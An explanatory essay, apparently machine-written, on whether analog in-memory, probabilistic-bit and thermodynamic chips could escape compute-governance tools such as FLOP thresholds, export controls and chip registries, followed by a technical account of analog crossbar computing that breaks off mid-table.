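# Would analog, probabilistic and thermodynamic chips undermine compute governance?

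## How computing power is used to govern AI

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware used to train and run it. ("Compute" means computing power.) Governments do this by attaching legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, or by restricting exports of powerful chips. Researchers have also proposed registering every advanced AI chip, or adding circuits that record or limit how the chips are used.

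Nearly all of these rules and proposals were developed with digital chips in mind, especially graphics processing units (GPUs), which store numbers as bits and do arithmetic on them. Some companies and university groups are building chips that calculate in other ways. An analog in-memory chip stores a model's weights, the numbers the model has learned, as physical quantities such as electrical conductance, and multiplies by them where they are stored. A probabilistic-bit chip uses circuits called p-bits, which flip randomly between 0 and 1 with an adjustable probability. A thermodynamic chip uses thermal noise, the random jitter of electrons in any warm circuit, as part of the calculation; some companies also sell p-bit chips as thermodynamic chips. If such chips did a large share of the world's AI work, rules written for digital arithmetic might no longer cover that work. How serious that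 would be depends on why regulators chose to govern AI through chips and on which properties of the hardware their tools rely on.

### Why regulators chose chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) made the first full case for governing AI through computing power. An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing power. Datasets, algorithms and trained models can be copied easily, and no government can reliably recover the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips are physical objects, and their supply chain is unusually concentrated. Sastry and colleagues argue that this makes computing power detectable, excludable and quantifiable in a way that the other inputs are not.

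Computing power is detectable because large AI systems are hard to hide. The biggest clusters of 2024 held tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. The buildings that house them can cover several football fields. But an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and a satellite picture of the roof does not show whether the machines beneath it are training a model or doing something else.

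Computing power is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others off it, and because a chip busy with one user's work can't do another's at the same time. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory size and communication bandwidth. Sastry and colleagues distinguish between using these figures to measure how much hardware somebody owns and using them to measure how much calculation went into a particular AI model. With GPUs, it is easy to convert one measure into the other. With an unconventional chip this could be difficult, since an inspector might count the chips in a building without any agreed way to say how many operations each performs.

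A few companies also dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced ones. It depends on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. They also estimated that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a regulator could monitor them closely without monitoring phones, cars and laptops. They concede that the supply chain may not stay this concentrated.

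Computing power is useful for governing AI because it strongly affects what a model can do. Researchers have found "scaling laws", by which a model's error falls predictably as its developers increase its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. The computation used to train notable models doubled about every six months in the years before 2024, growing by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. But training computation is only a rough measure of capability. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins at a superhuman level, took about a hundredth of the computation of a model like GPT-4. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports estimates that these improvements are equivalent to doubling training computation every nine months. It therefore recommends using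 the amount of training computation only as a filter to identify models for closer scrutiny.

Those objections concern how much calculation a dangerous model needs. Unconventional chips raise the separate question of whether a regulator could still recognise and measure that calculation.

### Counting operations

The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers stored in floating-point form, which is the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares a total in FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed.

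Training sets a model's weights, and training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Inference means running the trained model, for instance to answer a question. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the training compute, but a popular service produces so many answers that total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. Both training and inference mostly run on accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI calculations. The best-known type is the GPU.

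An accelerator spends most of its time on multiply-accumulates, in which it multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. By convention, each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. A neural network passes signals from layer to layer by multiplying each signal by a weight and summing the results, so nearly all of its arithmetic has this form.

That regularity yields a common rule of thumb for the training compute of a large language model:

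training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, almost all of them weights, and a token is a piece of text about the size of a short word. The 6 in the formula is the number of operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in one multiply-accumulate, which counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Training then runs backwards through the network to compute how each parameter should change. This takes two more multiply-accumulates per parameter, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to compute the adjustment to the weight, which adds four operations. The formula leaves out some smaller computations. For models that use only part of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters count.

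Take a model with 10^11 parameters (a hundred billion) and 2 × 10^13 training tokens (twenty trillion):

6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Nvidia's H100 accelerator, from 2022, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s. Sastry and colleagues assume in a cost estimate that a training run achieves 30 per cent of the peak. At that rate, 10,000 of these chips would need about 47 days. They would draw nearly 13 megawatts throughout, before cooling, at 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip system. Hardware and power use on this scale make training detectable.

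A developer can do this calculation before renting any chips, because it requires only the sizes of the model and its training data. But it assumes that training consists of multiply-accumulates in roughly the proportions just given.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law imposes duties on a developer. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets one at 10^25 FLOP. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and requires its developer to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine model developers began in August 2026. The compute total is cumulative and includes fine-tuning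 (further training on a narrower set of data) and the generation of synthetic training data. It therefore includes some inference, since developers make synthetic data by running a model.

The American thresholds now in state law are ten times higher. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) count towards the total. The state's technology department must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definition of a frontier model, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

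New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same 10^26 threshold and counts the same stages of training. A developer above the threshold must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. One with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Registration is already open, and in November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. Illinois has enacted its own frontier-AI law, SB 315, which Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists as starting in 2027. Before any of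 these states set a threshold, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The model in the worked example would exceed the European threshold by a fifth, but it would need about eight times as much training compute to reach the American one.

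All these thresholds depend on developers reporting their compute honestly. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them. Even for ordinary chips, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. The thresholds also assume that training breaks down into discrete operations which everyone counts in the same way, though their drafters had little reason to spell this out. That is close enough to true on a GPU. In an analog chip, a current flowing through a grid of memory cells can carry out thousands of multiplications at once, and somebody has to decide whether the legal term "operation" covers them. The thresholds further assume that a given number of operations produces roughly the same capability on different machines. Otherwise, a single number could not serve as a proxy for risk across different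 kinds of chip.

### Export rules and chip registries

Export rules apply to the chip itself, regardless of what model it later trains. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and revised the restrictions a year later. When Ansari surveyed the rules in April 2026, they depended on two entries in the US control list, 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them, which used performance thresholds to define restricted items. The main measure, total processing performance, combines a chip's multiply-accumulate rate with the bit length of the numbers it processes. The controls also cover chipmaking equipment, notably ASML's lithography machines.

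A chip registry would record who owns each controlled chip and where it is. Sastry and colleagues outline an international version in which producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to an auditable ledger, and each chip would carry a physical identifier from the factory onwards. International schemes like this were still concepts or in early negotiation in April 2026.

The performance thresholds work only if a chip's maker can state its speed in standard units and that speed tracks the chip's usefulness for AI. A registry doesn't need that figure once a chip is on the list, but speed currently determines which chips are listed. The registry also depends on there being few factories to watch. Sastry and colleagues think it would be very hard to build a secret plant that makes untraced "ghost chips" close to the state of the art. That argument is sound for GPUs, but it would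 be much weaker for a chip that could do useful AI work without needing a state-of-the-art factory. Whether unconventional chips would undermine compute governance therefore depends as much on how they are made as on how they compute.

Export rules have gaps for ordinary hardware too. Ansari points out that they depend on officials being able to verify who uses a chip after its sale and to spot diversion through third countries, but the rules provide no way to do either.

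### Hardware-enabled mechanisms

Engineers could close some of those gaps with hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features built into a chip or its board that report on, verify or limit its use. One proposal would restrict how many other chips a chip can exchange data with at full speed, so that nobody could assemble a large training cluster without permission. Another would have the chip check for a valid digital licence and slow down or stop when it expired. A third would count the operations a chip performs. Sastry and colleagues call enforcement through these mechanisms highly speculative and warn that a remote off-switch would be a target for attackers.

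Ansari sorted 20 hardware-level mechanisms by purpose and rated how close each was to use. On-chip metering was one of the least mature, with no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to spread. The H100 already contains counters that track floating-point operations, which metering could build on, but they were designed for debugging and would not stop a determined owner from falsifying the count.

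A meter of this sort works only if there are digital operations to count, and a licence check needs digital circuitry that can hold a cryptographic key and block the chip's work. Some proposals for spotting AI workloads also depend on the chip's internal workings. One signal that Ansari lists is the share of multiply-accumulates among the instructions a processor executes, which has no obvious counterpart on a chip made of p-bits. The change of hardware would barely affect other forms of monitoring. Cloud companies keep billing records and can check their customers' identities whatever kind of chip they rent out, and power meters work at the level of the building. Ansari rates billing records and coarse power monitoring as deployable now.

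## Three answers to the question

Few writers on AI governance have considered analog, p-bit or thermodynamic chips. Ansari's survey of hardware mechanisms concentrated on the machines that train and run large neural networks, and did not systematically cover neuromorphic chips (which imitate networks of neurons), quantum computers or optical computers. Its list of omissions does not even mention analog in-memory, p-bit or thermodynamic chips. Lawyers who criticise compute thresholds tend to focus on other problems. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn (2026) expect thresholds counted in training operations to become obsolete, but all their reasons concern better models, and they do not discuss unusual chips. One of their examples is Google DeepMind's Griffin, which performs about as well as transformers, the usual design for language models, after training on less than a sixth as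 many tokens.

People working on related subjects have taken positions that imply three answers. Some expect the rules to miss unconventional hardware. Others expect such hardware to have too little effect, or to arrive too late, to make a difference. A third group expects compute controls to weaken for many reasons, including new kinds of chip, but thinks regulators can keep up by revising the rules. Most of these people had other chips in mind, so applying their arguments here takes some inference.

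### The rules will miss these chips

In *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026) make the fullest case that current rules do not fit new hardware. They write about neuromorphic chips. A GPU multiplies large blocks of numbers in step with a clock, whereas the artificial neurons in the designs they describe stay idle until an input reaches them, then pass on brief pulses called spikes. The chip's energy use rises with the number of spikes.

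Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that more FLOP means more capability. Kashif and colleagues argue that this assumption fails on event-driven hardware, because spikes do not convert one for one into floating-point operations and a capable system may use very few FLOP. A law based only on FLOP could then miss a powerful model. Their main evidence is a benchmark in which IBM's NorthPole chip ran a three-billion-parameter language model far more efficiently than an H100, but the benchmark measured inference, while the thresholds count training compute.

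Regulators could not have just switched to another unit. Makers of neuromorphic chips used to report their results in synaptic operations per second, joules per inference or spikes per neuron, and each group picked tasks that suited its own design. In 2023 a consortium of universities and companies proposed a common set of tests, NeuroBench, which compares chips by accuracy, speed and energy use on the same task. These tests help buyers choose a chip, but they would not measure how much computation went into training a particular model.

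Kashif and colleagues also point to chips that keep learning while in use. A limit on cumulative training compute is easiest to apply if training ends at some point, but a chip that adjusts its weights with every new input keeps training for as long as it is used. An auditor would also have no fixed set of weights to inspect, since the weights sit inside the hardware and keep changing. The researchers think export controls might fail as well, because controls that sort chips by compute thresholds could miss neuromorphic chips entirely.

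We can only infer how much of this applies to the other kinds of chip. The argument about counting applies well to p-bit and thermodynamic chips, which draw random samples or let a circuit settle instead of performing a list of multiplications. It applies less well to analog in-memory chips, which perform the same multiply-accumulates as a GPU, so the usual estimate of compute from the size of the model and its training data still works. The argument about continuous learning applies only to chips that can change their own weights, so it does not apply to an analog chip loaded once with a finished model.

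The paper is weaker on scale. Its examples of neuromorphic hardware in use are mostly small devices, such as health monitors and vehicles, while the legal thresholds are meant to catch the largest models. Kashif and colleagues concede that the supply chain is "still juvenile", with small production runs, high design costs and trouble scaling up. They show that FLOP is a poor description of a neuromorphic chip, but not that anyone could soon train a frontier model on one.

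An earlier version of the argument relied on efficiency. In *The Looming Regulatory Gap*, a project for a course on AI governance, Waggoner (2024) predicted that better GPUs, neuromorphic chips and quantum computers would quickly make rules based only on compute or cost obsolete or insufficient. The reasoning is sound for cost, because if operations become ten times cheaper, a limit in dollars allows ten times as much training. But a chip that uses a tenth of the energy per operation still performs the operation, so the FLOP count doesn't change. More developers could then afford to cross the threshold, and the law would cover more models. A chip escapes a FLOP threshold only if it produces the same capability with fewer countable operations, or with none.

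FLOP accounting is already flawed for digital chips. Training runs fall well short of a chip's peak speed, so the number of chips in a building does not determine how much work they do. An operation on 4-bit numbers counts the same as one on 16-bit numbers, and designers increasingly build chips around different basic operations. A single figure was a tolerable summary while nearly everyone used similar GPUs, but it gets worse as designs diverge, and analog and probabilistic chips would make them diverge much more.

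At least one chip maker would welcome AI that governments could not control. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) described Verdon, the co-founder of the p-bit chip start-up Extropic, as working to make artificial general intelligence arrive quickly and stay "beyond the control of a single corporation or government". He also founded effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants faster AI development. A regulator might reasonably take note of what a supplier wants, but it has no bearing on whether the chips could deliver it.

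### Little will change in the years that matter

Hardware specialists have long doubted unconventional AI chips. De Maesschalck (2018), in *NVIDIA disses alternative architectures at machine learning event*, reported that Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, had dismissed computing in memory, analog computing and neuromorphic computing in a talk. Dally thought that digital processors with memory tailored to AI calculations, like Nvidia's own Volta, were the best choice for data centres. Nvidia had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but researchers who don't sell GPUs have since raised more specific objections.

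The main objection for analog chips is that they are poorly suited to training. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of the field, describes them as well suited to inference, because the weights stay fixed and each calibration of the chip serves many uses. During training, the weights change continually. One option the survey describes is to use analog hardware for inference and limited fine-tuning, and conventional accelerators for full pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Analog chips are also poorly suited to some parts of inference. Language models rely on attention, which compares each token with earlier ones and involves more than multiplying by stored weights. An analog chip would therefore have to support more kinds of operation or work alongside a digital processor.

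The energy savings are also less certain than they look, because analog circuits have to exchange data with digital ones through converters that use power and take up space. *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) assesses memristors, memory cells whose resistance can store a weight, and warns that the converters could cancel the advantage of computing in memory. In ISAAC, an influential design, the supporting circuits use roughly half of the energy. The assessment concerns chips for cameras, but an analog chip for language models would need converters too.

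Thermodynamic chips are further behind. Stephen Whitelam, a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, says in Quanta Magazine's *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow* that the designs so far are "only as capable as the small digital neural networks of around 1990". Whitelam designs such computers himself and hopes that larger circuits will do better. The start-up Normal Computing built its first prototype from eight connected circuits. Their natural noise was too faint to drive the calculation, so the researchers had to add more with a random-number generator, which used energy. Normal's later chip, CN101, processes data digitally, and outside experts had yet to assess it when Quanta Magazine described it.

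Sastry and colleagues discussed what this means for governance in a footnote. They considered neuromorphic chips useful mainly for inference and thought these would probably still need the silicon supply chain in the short term. They called quantum computing distant and poorly suited to training, and optical computing mostly speculative. More generally, they thought better hardware might make AI development more efficient without removing the need for computing power. Even if the new chips succeeded, somebody would still have to manufacture them, and a developer who wanted the most capable model would still need a great many.

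Ansari gives one way of dating "the short term": the leverage that comes from concentrated chipmaking lasts until about 2032 in a pessimistic case and about 2036 in an optimistic one. If frontier training stays on digital chips until then, other changes will have determined what happens to compute governance before analog or thermodynamic chips could.

This case rests on hardware forecasts, which can become outdated, especially now that AI tools are shortening parts of the chip-design process. It is also stronger for training than for inference, since several sources that doubt analog training consider analog inference plausible. A regulator who only wants to know who is training frontier models could ignore analog inference for some years. But a regulator who wants to limit how many copies of a model somebody can run would have to consider any large stock of efficient inference chips, whatever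 hardware trained the model.

### Governance will weaken but can adapt

Sastry and colleagues are less reassuring in their main text than in the footnote. They say compute governance works best when a given capability takes a lot of computation, when computation is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data centre. All three conditions are weakening, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed, ordinary progress in chips makes it cheaper, and new training methods can spread the work over several smaller sites. AI computing therefore becomes "somewhat less governable" each year.

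They list more specialised chip designs among the reasons why a dollar buys more operations every year, so unconventional chips fit this account. A successful analog or thermodynamic chip would make computation cheaper, and by using less power it could also allow smaller, less conspicuous data centres. This would worsen a problem regulators already have. They can plan around a steady decline in cost, but a hundredfold jump in efficiency within a few years would give them much less time.

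The decline also affects some goals more than others. Sastry and colleagues distinguish between reaching a fixed level of capability, which keeps getting cheaper, and reaching the frontier, which keeps getting more expensive. As long as larger training runs produce better models, the leading developers will spend their savings on still larger runs. The most capable models will come from a few organisations with enormous amounts of hardware, whatever its type, and a regulator can find those organisations. This reasoning fails if larger runs stop producing better models, or if developers can train frontier models on many scattered machines. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, but that it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the frontier.

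Some laws already provide for revision. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the Act's thresholds when necessary to reflect developments such as "increased hardware efficiency", a clause Harned quotes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that the Commission can also bring in a model below the threshold if it has high-impact capabilities, and that California's first review of its definition of a frontier model is due by 1 January 2027. These provisions could cover a model trained on unusual hardware, if somebody noticed it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold only as a first filter, and for that purpose a rough estimate in FLOP of the work done by an unusual chip might be enough.

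Harned expects the next disruption to come mostly from software. He discusses a language model that avoids matrix multiplication and needs as little as a tenth of the memory during training. He considers this approach easier to apply than alternative low-power chips, but he doesn't rule out a hardware breakthrough.

Changing a threshold helps when operations have become cheaper or more productive, but not when nobody can count them. If the Commission replaced 10^25 with another number, a developer using p-bit chips would still need a way to convert random flips into floating-point operations. The case for adaptation is therefore more convincing for analog in-memory chips than for thermodynamic ones. Time is also a constraint. Ansari considers existing tools sufficient for domestic reporting and licensing, but the more ambitious hardware mechanisms would take years to develop and spread. Even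 if engineers only had to design them for GPUs, that would leave almost no slack before advanced chipmaking reaches more countries.

### Where the answers part

Much of the disagreement is about four questions of fact, the most important being **what the chips can run**. If they can't train large models, the training thresholds lose little effectiveness. In September 2026, Extropic's *Z1T* presented transformer-like models for the company's Z1 chip, with a claimed hundredfold gain in energy efficiency over GPUs. That is some evidence against the view that p-bit chips will never run anything resembling a mainstream language model. But the post is about inference, and it pairs the Z1 with digital processors that handle the dense matrix multiplications. Sceptics can read it as support for their position, since every such system would still contain conventional hardware.

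**Whether the wording of the rules covers these chips** is a legal question that better chips will not settle. The rules count operations or multiply-accumulates, and Kashif and colleagues think such measures do not fit event-driven chips. A lawyer could argue that an analog chip performs multiply-accumulates in the ordinary sense of the words, but it would be hard to argue that a p-bit does.

People also disagree, mostly implicitly, about **whether anyone can monitor the chips**. Kashif and colleagues look inside the hardware, where changing analog states are hard to record or reproduce. Ansari's most readily available tools work from outside, through billing records and electricity meters. Both can be right, because a regulator might know who had rented a building full of thermodynamic chips without knowing what the renter had computed.

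The last dispute is **whether someone could make and run these chips unseen**. Sastry and colleagues say that new chips would still need the silicon supply chain, but how reassuring that is depends on which part of the chain they would need. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, but many more can make older ones. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) cites an analog accelerator made on a 28-nanometre process, several generations behind the leading edge, that was about 25 times as energy-efficient as a digital circuit of the same generation. If chips like that could do a useful share of frontier AI work, a regulator would have more factories to watch and less electricity use to detect.

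## Analog chips: how they compute and what they can run

Engineers build analog in-memory chips to avoid moving data. A GPU repeatedly fetches a model's weights from memory, and for a large language model the fetching can take more time and energy than the arithmetic. An analog in-memory chip computes where the weights are stored, which can save a lot of energy, but the results are inexact and rewriting the weights is slow. Both drawbacks affect which models the chips can run and whether they could ever train one.

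### Arithmetic in a crossbar

The central component is the crossbar, a grid of wires with a small memory device wherever a row crosses a column. Engineers represent a weight by adjusting a device's conductance, which is how easily current passes through it. In phase-change memory, electrical pulses heat a material and make part of it crystalline, which conducts well, or amorphous, which conducts poorly. Resistive memory relies on a thin conducting filament between two electrodes, as *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices* explains.

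To multiply a list of inputs by the stored weights, the chip applies each input as a voltage to one row. By Ohm's law, the current through a device equals the voltage times the conductance, so each device multiplies one input by one weight. The currents in a column flow into a shared wire, which carries their sum, by Kirchhoff's current law. An analog-to-digital converter at the end of each column then converts the total current to a binary number.

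A crossbar with two rows and two columns is enough to show the method. The conductances here are in microsiemens (µS):

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (0.2 volts) | 10 µS | 20 µS |
| Row 2 (0.1 volts) | 30 µS | 5 µS |

Volts times microsiemens gives microamperes (µA), so the two columns carry:

column 1: 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 5 µA

column 2: 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.5 µA

The grid performs all four multiply-accumulates at once, and a much larger grid takes about as long. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) describes an IBM chip with 34 crossbars. Each crossbar has 512 rows and 2,048 columns and holds over a million devices.

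Many weights are negative but a conductance can't be, so designers represent a weight as the difference between the conductances of two devices. A weight of −15 could be a device at 5 µS minus one at 20 µS, with the circuit subtracting one current from the other. IBM's chip uses two or four devices per weight. It also varies the length of each input pulse instead of its voltage and adds up the resulting charge, which gives the same product.

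### Noise, drift and precision

Suppose the 30 µS device in the example ends up at 27 µS. Column 1 then carries 4.7 µA instead of 5 µA. A converter with steps of 1 µA would round that back to the correct value, but it would also round column 2's 4.5 µA to either 4 or 5. In real crossbars, converters round the outputs, devices miss their target conductance, random noise disturbs every reading, and the voltage falls slightly along the wires, so distant devices receive less than they should.

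Conductances also drift after programming. IBM ran a small language model, ALBERT, on a phase-change chip, and *Demonstration of Transformer Based ALBERT Model on a 14nm Analog AI Inference Chip* reports an accuracy loss of roughly 5 per cent over 30 days. Recalibration reduced the loss to less than 1 per cent.

Engineers often express the combined error as a number of effective bits. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos et al., 2026) describes a chip from IBM and the memory maker Micron that uses 3D flash, the memory in solid-state drives. The researchers programmed each device to one of 16 conductance levels, nominally 4 bits, but the measured errors reduced the effective precision to between 3 and 4 bits. Slower readings were more accurate but used more energy.

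Developers often compress digital language models to 4-bit weights with little loss. Analog chips' 3 to 4 bits of precision is close to this, but *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) found that off-the-shelf language models fall short of 4-bit performance on analog hardware. The calculations are noisy, and the chips also restrict the precision of inputs and outputs. The IBM-led team trained the models further with artificial noise, which made their weights more tolerant of it. In simulations of analog hardware, adapted versions of Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and a one-billion-parameter Llama model came close to digital models with 4-bit weights. On a real chip, similar fine-tuning raised average accuracy in the ALBERT test by 4.4 per cent.

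Designers can also get more precision by using more hardware. In bit-slicing, they divide a long number into short pieces, store each piece in a separate crossbar and combine the partial results digitally. *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes bit-slicing done at Peking University with 3-bit devices. The results were exact, but three multiplications by a 4×4 matrix at 12-bit precision took 288 low-precision operations. High-precision tasks can therefore lose much of the advantage of analog arithmetic.

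### Converters and the digital remainder

Converters and other supporting circuits take up far more of the chip than the crossbar. In the IBM–Micron design, the converters, input drivers and control circuits need about 5 square millimetres, compared with 0.25 for the memory that does the multiplying. These supporting circuits also use energy. EnCharge AI, an American start-up, makes an analog chip called the EN100 that adds up electric charge on capacitors instead of current through resistors. Its chief executive cites a figure for published analog chips of 150 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W), counting only matrix multiplication. Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, calculated from the company's specifications that the whole EN100 delivers about 24 TOPS/W. Data movement, memory and control account for the difference.

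The measured efficiency of research chips is also closer to that of GPUs than headlines suggest. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) gives up to 4.5 TOPS/W for leading GPUs at 8-bit precision. IBM's 2023 chip reached up to 12.4 TOPS/W, nearly three times as much, and the IBM–Micron chip reached up to 4.2, slightly less than the GPUs. However, peak figures overstate a GPU's efficiency when a language model writes an answer one token at a time, because the GPU spends much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. A crossbar avoids that wait.

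Attention does not fit this scheme, because it multiplies two sets of numbers that the model has only just computed. To do this multiplication, a crossbar would first need one set programmed into its devices, a slow step that would have to be repeated for each new text. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, note that even a chip with permanently fixed weights has to move this data around. Ambrogio and colleagues say that attention requires converting the signals to digital form.

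Attention also uses some ordinary stored weights to prepare each token for comparison. A crossbar can multiply by those weights, but Rahman and Qian found in *Attention Under Attack* that they were among the parts of a transformer most sensitive to analog noise. In one experiment, Williams, Jin and Papp moved attention itself into analog hardware. They trained a language model to use the response of an optical resonator, a device in which light circulates, in place of the usual attention formula, and passed the model's data through a real resonator.

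### Why training is harder

A crossbar can do the multiplications for both the forward and the backward pass of training, because signals can enter through the columns as well as the rows. Changing the weights afterwards is the difficult part.

A pulse that raises a device's conductance usually changes it by a different amount than a pulse that lowers it. If an upward pulse adds 1 µS and a downward pulse removes only 0.6 µS, ten of each leave the conductance 4 µS too high, though the intended change was zero. Over many updates, such errors pull the weights away from the values that training should find. A device with 16 conductance levels also can't record a typical update, because the update is much smaller than the gap between two levels.

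Analog memory also wears out as it is rewritten. Ambrogio and colleagues write that because it has finite endurance and is slow and power-hungry to program, every weight has to be in place before inference starts. Training rewrites the weights constantly. At ten million tokens per update, the 20-trillion-token training run in the earlier worked example would change every weight two million times, whereas flash memory typically survives only thousands of rewrites. Other types of memory last longer, but they would still need to be fast and accurate enough for training.

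Researchers have made progress on the asymmetry. *Towards Exact Gradient-based Training on Analog In-memory Computing* (2024) proved that gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, leaves a permanent error on asymmetric devices, and that an alternative called Tiki-Taka can remove the error under certain assumptions. Tiki-Taka collects the updates in a second crossbar and gradually transfers them to the main weights. *Assessing the Performance of Analog Training for Transfer Learning* (2025) tested a later version by adapting an image model to a new task. Both studies used simulated devices.

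Adapting a finished model is easier than training one from scratch. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) left a model's original weights untouched and trained a small set of added ones, saving up small updates until they were large enough to program into the devices. Under modelled analog noise, this improved fine-tuning of Llama models with one billion and eight billion parameters. Li (2026) was more cautious, keeping the fixed weights in analog memory and handling the added ones on a digital processor, which added only 4 per cent overhead per layer. Neither method does full pretraining.

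### Peking University's equation solver

The Peking University chips offer a different way to help with training. They solve matrix equations, which means finding the x for which Ax = b, given the matrix A and the product b. Zuo and colleagues connected a crossbar to amplifiers in a feedback loop, and the circuit settled on an approximate x in a single step.

The approximation is crude, accurate to only about 2.4 bits in one example. The researchers used a second set of crossbars to multiply the answer by A at high precision, measured how far the result was from b, and solved again for the remaining error. Each cycle added about 3 bits of precision. After ten cycles they had inverted a 16×16 matrix with 24-bit precision, comparable to 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. They measured this on real chips made with a commercial 40-nanometre process, though a personal computer controlled the equipment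 and the step that finds the rough answer ran on a separate circuit board.

The paper also says the approach could offer 1,000 times the throughput and 100 times the energy efficiency of digital processors, but these are best-case estimates that assume faster amplifiers and larger crossbars, and the throughput comparison is with a single GPU core. A news report republished by Peking University (2025) presented the figures as a comparison with Nvidia's H100. An H100 has more than 14,000 cores, so a solver 1,000 times as fast as one core would still be far slower than the whole chip. Using the circuit speeds it had measured, the team modelled about ten times the throughput of one core and three to five times the energy efficiency for a 128×128 matrix.

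Anatrix, a Chinese start-up, has since put the solver on a single chip. According to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip for one-step matrix solving* (2026), the AX100 completed tape-out in October 2026 and solved a matrix equation in under 100 nanoseconds. The company also tried it on second-order training, which uses both the slope and the curvature of the model's error to choose each update. The resources needed for updates fell by 92 per cent for one model and 56 per cent for another. The models had 2.93 million and 2.72 million parameters, according to *首颗全集成模拟计算芯片流片* (2026) on the Chinese trade site RFID世界网.

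This is the best recent evidence that analog hardware could contribute to training, but it is limited. The AX100 solves equations and does not store the model, so other hardware presumably did the rest of the training. Some of the savings may also come from the second-order method, which can need fewer updates. The method scales badly because the full curvature matrix for 2.72 million parameters would have about seven trillion entries, so developers have to approximate it with much smaller blocks.

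### What analog hardware has run

The largest model in any announcement is the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. The British company Lumai (2026), which calculates with light, says its Iris Nova server runs this and the 8-billion-parameter version in real time. The table lists this claim alongside the other main demonstrations and products.

| Hardware | Task | Accuracy | Energy | Basis of the figures |
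|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM phase-change chips (Ambrogio and colleagues) | Speech transcription, 45 million weights on five chips | 98.1% of the software version's | Up to 12.4 TOPS/W | Measurement, with some steps done off the chips |
| IBM phase-change chip (*Demonstration of Transformer Based ALBERT Model*) | Seven language tasks, 7.1 million weights | 1.8% below software | No figure | Measurement |
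| IBM–Micron flash chip (Narayanan and colleagues) | Image recognition, 11 million weights | 0.4 points below software with 10 categories, 3.2 with 100 | Up to 4.2 TOPS/W | Measurement, with some steps in software |
| Peking University solver (Zuo and colleagues) | Inverting a 16×16 matrix | 24 bits | Up to 100 times better than digital | Measured accuracy, estimated energy |
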